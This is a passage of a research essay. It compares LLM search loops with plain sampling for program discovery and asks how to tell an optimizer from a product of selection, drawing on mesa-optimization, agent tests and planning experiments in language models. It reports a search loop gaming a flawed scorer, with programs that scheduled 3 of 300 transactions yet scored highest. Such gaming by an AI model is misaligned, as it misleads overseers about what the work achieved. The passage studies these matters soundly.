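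At these prices, a loop would still be the better choice for the three-step problem. Its 600 attempts cost as much as 3,600 samples, which together have a 3 per cent chance of success. But if the problem needs only one step with a 2 per cent chance, a loop of 100 attempts succeeds 87 per cent of the time, while 600 samples for the same money almost always succeed.

The table gives the loops' best score divided by that of independent sampling, with the range across the three loops.

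| Task | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM (serving language models) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The loops had a large advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that a good program for this problem can be improved many times, as in the three-step example. They consider the margins lower bounds because, at these budgets, the loops were still improving while sampling had nearly stopped.

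A margin of a few per cent can also be decisive. AlphaEvolve set a record for packing 26 circles into a square by raising the sum of their radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358, an increase of 0.07 per cent. Sampling that trails a loop by 1 per cent would have fallen far short of that record. So sampling may be good enough for an engineer who wants a decent schedule, but not for a mathematician trying to beat the best known result.

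Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source loop, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of 20 dollars per problem. Independent sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A method that also showed the model some earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran, did at least as well on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. The result with random examples is hard to reconcile with the collapse in *DeltaEvolve*, so the value of choosing good examples probably depends on the rest of the system. On the sphere problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres and the three methods at most 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so the gap doesn't measure the value of its loop.

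People's choices about the set-up made more difference than the choice of search method. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, and in one of three without them. On a problem about an uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three other methods improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large. The hints and the reformulation supplied some of the designer's knowledge, as the price limits did in the market of six traders.

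Much of a loop's benefit may come from its simplest part, which is keeping the best program so far and asking the model for changes to it. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) used only this step. With gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, the method packed the 26 circles with a total radius of 2.635983, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. It took about 7,000 attempts, and plain sampling did worse. The method also beat AlphaEvolve on a problem posed by Paul Erdős but fell short on one about sums and differences of sets.

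Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, used the same keep-the-best rule as a baseline. They tested 30 loops on 12 combinations of model and problem, generating more than 3.1 million programs. No loop was reliably better across the combinations, and versions of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, generally did worse than simpler loops. Each loop had only five runs per combination, so the study could have missed small advantages.

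Even the ranking of loops can depend on how many runs each one gets. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues found that a loop called EvoX was the worst of three on Cloudcast with one run and the best with forty. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues examined 121 runs of four loops and found that about 30 per cent of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically only six changes away from the starting program, so most of the other changes did not contribute to it.

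The benefit of a search loop is therefore only what it adds over sampling with the same model, prompt, scorer and token budget. By that standard, keeping the best program clearly helps on some problems. The more elaborate search methods have not shown a general advantage, though these tests did not include AlphaEvolve, which is not open to outside researchers.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

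The 98 per cent in the earlier example is for a perfect scorer. The table shows what happens if the scorer accepts every correct program but also some wrong ones, and the search returns one of the accepted programs at random.

| Model's success rate | Wrong programs that pass | Correct result, 200 attempts | Correct result, 20,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 98% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 67% |
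| 2% | 5% | 29% | 29% |
| 0.01% | none | 2% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.9% | 1% |

In the second row, about 3 per cent of all programs pass, and a third of those are wrong. More attempts add correct and wrong programs in the same proportion, so they don't help. If correct programs are rare, even a scorer that passes one bad program in a hundred makes the search almost useless.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in programming tests with limited coverage. When a wrong answer did more harm than no answer, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Programs that passed the tests were also wrong more often when weaker models wrote them, so resampling could not bring those models up to the level of a sufficiently strong model.

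*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), however, reports that a wrong answer from a stronger model is more likely to pass a fixed check. Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and 5 per cent of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 80 per cent of the time and 20 per cent of its wrong programs pass. Then 31 per cent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, but only 5 per cent of the strong model's are. A scorer's error rate measured with one model therefore doesn't apply to another.

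More attempts can make the result of a search worse when the scorer gives a wrong program the highest score. The scorer for transaction scheduling rewarded finishing early but never checked that the schedule included every transaction. One loop, AdaEvolve, found a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions and scored five times as high as the best independent sample. After Oved and colleagues excluded programs that left out transactions, AdaEvolve's advantage shrank to 2 per cent. Two of its forty runs had found such programs. If each run has a 5 per cent chance of finding one, a search that keeps the best of ten runs will select one 40 per cent of the time, and a search that keeps the best of forty will do so 87 per cent of the time. The loop also makes these programs more common by returning high scorers to the prompt, and in one run the 69 best programs all left out transactions.

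Random error in the scores has a milder effect of the same kind. If 50 programs are equally good and each measured score is typically off by 2 points, the winner will on average look 4.5 points better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues found such a gap when they used several methods to design procedures for solving competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the questions used for selection and new ones, compared with about 5 points for a simple majority vote among repeated answers. The new questions were probably harder, which would explain the drop for the majority vote. Pelleriti and colleagues found that two of the four loops overfitted the public tests on at least 30 per cent of the programming contest problems.

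Some scorers are almost free of these problems. When AlphaEvolve looked for matrix multiplication methods, the scorer rounded every number to a whole or half number so that it could check each method exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) likewise recalculated its final bound with exact fractions. An exact check establishes the result no matter how the system found it. If a sampling baseline did just as well, the result would still be valid, but the explanation for its discovery would change.

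### Random controls in training

Simple baselines had already changed how researchers saw neural architecture search, an earlier kind of outer search that automates the design of neural networks by trying many structures. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, drew structures at random and stopped training the poor ones early. This did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on a standard language task and a standard image task. Results improved further when the random structures shared trained weights, as they do in ENAS. The random search still chose from a range of structures that experts had designed, so the results are evidence only against the value of the search method.

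Training can even make a search worse. Beck and colleagues adjusted a model's weights during a search by making small random changes and learning from the resulting scores. The average program improved, but the best one was worse than when they made the same kind of random changes without learning from the scores. Sampling from the unchanged model was better than either. A search for a single outstanding program needs variety, which training for a good average can reduce.

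In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program checks the model's answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. As a control, Rulin Shao and colleagues replaced the check with random rewards in 2025. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Meta's Llama models and the open model OLMo2 improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on a 2025 mathematics competition.

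Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, a limit on how much one training step may change the probability of a piece of text. Random rewards push each probability up as often as down, but clipping can limit the falls more than the rises. If the limit is 20 per cent in either direction, for example, it restrains only the falls of a piece of text with a probability of 0.9, because a 20 per cent rise would take the probability above 1. On average, this strengthens what the model already tends to do. Qwen tended to reason in the style of computer code, which worked well on these problems, while other models lacked a habit that helped as much.

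*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8 per cent. On newly generated calculation problems, Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards, but its training became unstable with random ones. This is strong evidence that memorization contributed to the original result, although calculation problems may also leave less room for Qwen's code-like reasoning.

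Other researchers dispute both accounts. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and they report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are, and that the training data in its experiments did not overlap with Qwen's. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings were accompanied by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Two versions of OLMo-2 also changed by different amounts after training on identical answers and rewards, so the effect depends heavily on the starting model.

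Whatever the mechanism, an improvement in Qwen's score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a new kind of reward taught it anything. To credit the reward, a researcher needs to compare it with random rewards, test several families of models, and use problems newer than all the models. The gains of 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones also don't show that correct rewards supply only a quarter of the improvement, since the two kinds of training may raise the score in different ways.

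## Telling an optimizer from the product of a selection process

The matrix multiplication method that AlphaEvolve found is a fixed list of operations. A computer that follows the list saves a multiplication without considering any alternatives, because AlphaEvolve did all the searching beforehand. Similarly, an agent that behaves well may just be carrying out responses that evolution or training kept after trying a great many. Its success is then evidence that a search took place, but not that the agent did the searching.

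*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is optimized to keep water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the designer did the searching for a good shape.

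The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimizer, since it searches for parameters that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the trained network runs a search of its own, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

The two kinds of network can behave identically until conditions change. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching doors in mazes, and all the doors are red. In a maze with blue doors, the network might head for a red object instead. It could be following a habit of moving towards red things, or it could be planning routes to them. If somebody blocked its usual route, a planner could work out a detour, while the habit would probably fail unless training had included similar obstacles.

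### When training favours an internal search

Some tasks need no internal search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for instance. Hubinger and colleagues expect more diverse tasks to favour mesa-optimizers, and they illustrate this with a toy model. Training supplies *P* bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. There are *N* situations, and each needs its own response. Training can tune the responses directly, which spreads its bits over all *N* situations. It can also spend *f*(*x*) bits on building an internal search, which then supplies *x* bits in whatever situation arises. Each situation receives

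(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

If *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², the best division is as follows.

| Situations | Bits per situation from direct tuning | Bits from internal search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 200 or more | 0 | 100 |

The model assumes that no response works in more than one situation, which is often false. ZI-C traders follow one simple rule under many different supply and demand schedules, and the auction's rules produce the rational outcome. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a demand for fast answers favours responses worked out in advance. A demand for short programs favours search, because a general method for solving mazes takes up less space than a list of routes.

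### Trying many options or acting once

This definition of an optimizer excludes a heat-seeking missile that steers towards its target by formula, without comparing alternatives. Abram Demski thinks such systems deserve their own category, and in *Selection vs Control* he divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process can try and score many candidates, with only its final choice counting, whereas every action matters in a control process because it gets only one path through the world. A chess program combines the two, since it plays each game only once but searches many possible moves before making one.

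Traders are controllers because their trades are binding. A seller who tries a high ask may lose a sale, whereas AlphaEvolve can discard a bad program and lose only the computation it used.

Demski's distinction also explains why some baselines are easier to choose than others. An observer can compare the output of a selection process with a randomly drawn candidate, but a controller takes only one path, so the observer has to decide what else it might have done. In Gode and Sunder's markets, the students were far more efficient than ZI-U traders but slightly less efficient than ZI-C traders. How much the students' skill seems to contribute therefore depends on which random traders they are compared with.

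Demski admits some confusion about how to draw the distinction. Evolution is a selection process because it tries many organisms, but it has no practice runs before the results count. The distinction may be more about two ways of analysing a system than about two types of system.

### Whole systems that optimize

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and continues to do so if something disturbs it. The definition does not require a search or a goal represented inside anything. A bottle cap does not qualify, because spilled water does not return to the bottle. A ball in a valley qualifies, but only weakly, because a small barrier can stop it.

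The market of six traders also passes if people may resell and keep trading. Suppose each person can hold at most one unit, and a seller's cost is what a unit is worth to that seller. There are 20 ways to distribute the three units. In the only efficient one, the buyers with values 10 and 8 each hold a unit and the seller with cost 9 keeps the third. If people meet at random and trade whenever both gain, the units eventually reach this distribution from any of the others. If an experimenter then takes the unit from the buyer with value 10 and gives it to the buyer with value 4, further trading restores the efficient distribution.

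The market as a whole is therefore an optimizing system, although no part of it looks for the efficient distribution. Traders meet at random, and each checks only their own gain. If everyone accepted every trade, the units would move at random among the 20 distributions, and the market would be efficient only 5 per cent of the time. The no-loss rule is necessary here, but that does not make it the optimizer. Flint compares looking for the part that optimizes to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

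In other systems, such as a robot moving a vase, one part does stand out, because changing a few bits in the robot's memory can make it take the vase somewhere else. But a small change can redirect a system without revealing an optimizer. If the buyer with value 4 receives a new card with a value of 12, the market moves towards a different distribution, even though that buyer still only checks for a gain.

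### Formal tests for agents

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. The system could be a device with a fixed response to each input, or an agent that has a goal and mostly takes the best steps towards it. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to calculate which explanation fits the observed moves better. On a grid with four coloured balloons, 25 steps of running in circles favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one, while going straight to one balloon favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one.

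The test gave a 92 per cent probability that a hundred random moves came from a device, but only because the device explanation predicted them slightly better than the other explanation did. Both predicted the moves worse than giving each of the four directions an equal chance, which was not one of the options. Anyone applying the test to markets would need to add a random trader as a third explanation.

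A system can pass as an agent without searching. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contains a network that plays well even without the program's tree search. This network only reacts to positions, but as Orseau and colleagues note, it is much easier to say that it wants to win than to describe how it reacts to each one.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a test of this kind considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to fit a pipe could pass as an agent trying to block it. They propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse that has learned that the cheese is usually on the right will go right, but it would go left if it learned that the cheese had been moved there. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the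 same size if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues did not study traders, but the seller whose cost is 2 illustrates their criterion. If this seller learns from past trades, it asks 6, because buyers accept only half of asks at 8. If buyers start accepting 80% of asks at 8, the expected gain from asking 8 rises to 0.8 × (8 − 2) = 4.80, compared with 3.60 for asking 6, and the seller switches once its records reflect the change. A ZI-C seller keeps drawing asks from the same range, so it fails the test that the learning seller passes.

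Another change to the market could give a different result. If the exchange began charging sellers 3 dollars per sale, this learning seller would still calculate its gain as price minus cost and leave out the fee. A program that learned from the money in its account would detect the fee.

The test result also depends on what counts as part of the system. Gode and Sunder would presumably have programmed the no-loss rule differently for a market with fees, so the ZI-C trader and its programmers together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about thermostats and their designers, and about programs trained by reinforcement learning. After training, such a program usually fails the test on its own, but the program and its training process together pass.

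A trained network can still pass the test on its own if it can detect the change from its input. In the Amsterdam forecasting markets, the same GPT models followed trends when feedback was positive and mostly ignored them when it was negative. The models adapted, but they may have learned both responses during training, so their adaptation is not evidence of an internal search.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes or no. The score measures how much better an observer can predict behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal, more or less reliably, than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a mouse that chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, the score is

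*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2.

The score is zero if the mouse chooses at random, 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and 0.69 if it always does. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from where the cheese is.

Easy goals give lower scores. Suppose a mouse picks one of ten squares. If only one square has cheese, a mouse that always finds it scores ln 10, or 2.30. If nine squares have cheese, a mouse that always finds some scores at most 0.11, provided it has no favourite among the nine. Similarly, high efficiency in a double auction is weak evidence of skilled traders, because ZI-C traders can achieve it too.

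A mouse that turns towards cheese by a fixed reflex scores as high as one that plans its route. The score also depends on which goals the observer considers. Any system that always responds the same way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both this measure and attempts to find goals inside a model, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. That seems too strong, because if researchers specify the goal and the environment in advance, anyone can calculate the same score. But the score measures only how well that goal predicts behaviour in that environment, and choosing a different goal could change it completely.

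### Does competence require a model of the world?

None of these tests examines a system's internals, but a mathematical result links behaviour to what a system must contain. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that are given a goal and choose actions to achieve it. An agent that does well enough on a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an approximate model of its environment, which gives the probability of each outcome after each action. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can extract this model.

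The proof uses choices between two goals. For example, suppose a robot must try to lift a box 100 times, and its grip works 70 per cent of the time. Before it starts, it must bet that it will succeed either more than *k* times or at most *k* times. A competent robot bets on "more than *k*" up to *k* = 69 and on "at most *k*" from 70 upwards, so we can infer the 70 per cent from where its bets switch.

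If *P* is the true probability of an outcome, *n* the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and *δ* its failure rate relative to a perfect agent, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

If an outcome has a probability of one half, the estimate of that probability from a perfect agent that handles goals of 101 steps is off by at most 7 percentage points. With a failure rate of one half, the limit rises to 10 points. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and does not act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions and extends the result to less general agents.

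Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model of its environment. Such an agent could therefore rely on learned shortcuts in simple tasks. For broader tasks, their theorem shows that an agent cannot do well without learning how its environment works.

The theorem does not show that the agent plans, as the paper acknowledges. A table listing the best action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, because the same probabilities could be recovered from its entries, yet looking up an entry involves no search. Such a table would quickly become too large to store, which is a practical reason to expect a general agent to do some computation. But that computation could be a collection of shortcuts that each cover many goals, so we cannot tell from competence alone whether the agent searches.

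### Rhymes chosen in advance

Researchers can get more direct evidence by changing a network's internal activity and observing what it does. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Patterns of internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those patterns there and injected one for another word, the ending changed.

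*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts a test on 25 poems in which the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. But the Anthropic researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, so either their tools missed some or the model does not always plan.

It matters that they intervened instead of just reading the word off the model's activity. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could predict its future outputs from its internal state, but the task needs no planning. Hanna and Ameisen call it planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that prepare for it.

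They tested this on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" will follow. The smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest of the five, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, models that had been right did worse on "an". When they amplified those features fivefold in cases where a model had been wrong, the model did much better. The effect was much weaker when they blocked the features from acting through the rest of the network, so a direct link between "accountant" and "an" could not fully explain it.

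This is good evidence of planning, but only one word ahead. When the same models completed couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Google's small Gemma-2-2B solved the same rhyming task as Claude, but by improvising rather than planning.

Jacopin repeated the Claude experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a rhyme word at the line break usually made it the first word of the next line and left the rhyme unchanged. The features used for the injection came from a different method than Anthropic's, so they may have been the wrong ones. But Jacopin also replaced all of the model's internal activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without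 the replacement. Jacopin regards this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise suggests that where a model stores information about a coming rhyme depends on its size and architecture.

Even the Claude result doesn't show that the model is an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. Two candidate words were active at once, as we would expect if the model were comparing them, but also if it had only learned to activate rhyming words at the end of a line. To establish that there is an internal search, researchers would have to identify the process that scores the candidates and show that changing the scores changes which word the model chooses.
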